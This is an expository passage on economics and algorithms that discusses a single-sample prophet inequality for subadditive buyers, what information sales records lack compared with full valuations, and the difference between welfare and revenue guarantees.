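Chawla and Dang (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations*, show that a single sample from each buyer's distribution is enough to secure 1/120 of the prophet's welfare for subadditive buyers in any order. The constant matters mostly for the theory, because giving everything to one of n buyers at random secures 1/n, which is more than 1/120 with fewer than 120 buyers. Their rule can also take exponentially long to run, and they prove that part of it requires exponentially many questions about the valuations in general.

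A sample in these results is a buyer's whole valuation, or at least access to a buyer who can say what they would buy at any given prices. Sales records contain much less information. For instance, a record that the decorator bought the drawing doesn't show what they would have paid for the painting. A seller with only sales records therefore has to fit a model of the buyers first, and errors in the model carry over to the prices.

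The guarantees are for welfare, not revenue. In the example, the balanced prices bring the owner only 3.25 in revenue, out of an average welfare of 9 or 10. To guarantee revenue from subadditive buyers, Dütting and colleagues add either an entry fee for each buyer or a cap on the number of items each may buy. If each buyer's tastes for different items are independent, these methods earn a fraction of order 1/log log m of the best possible revenue.
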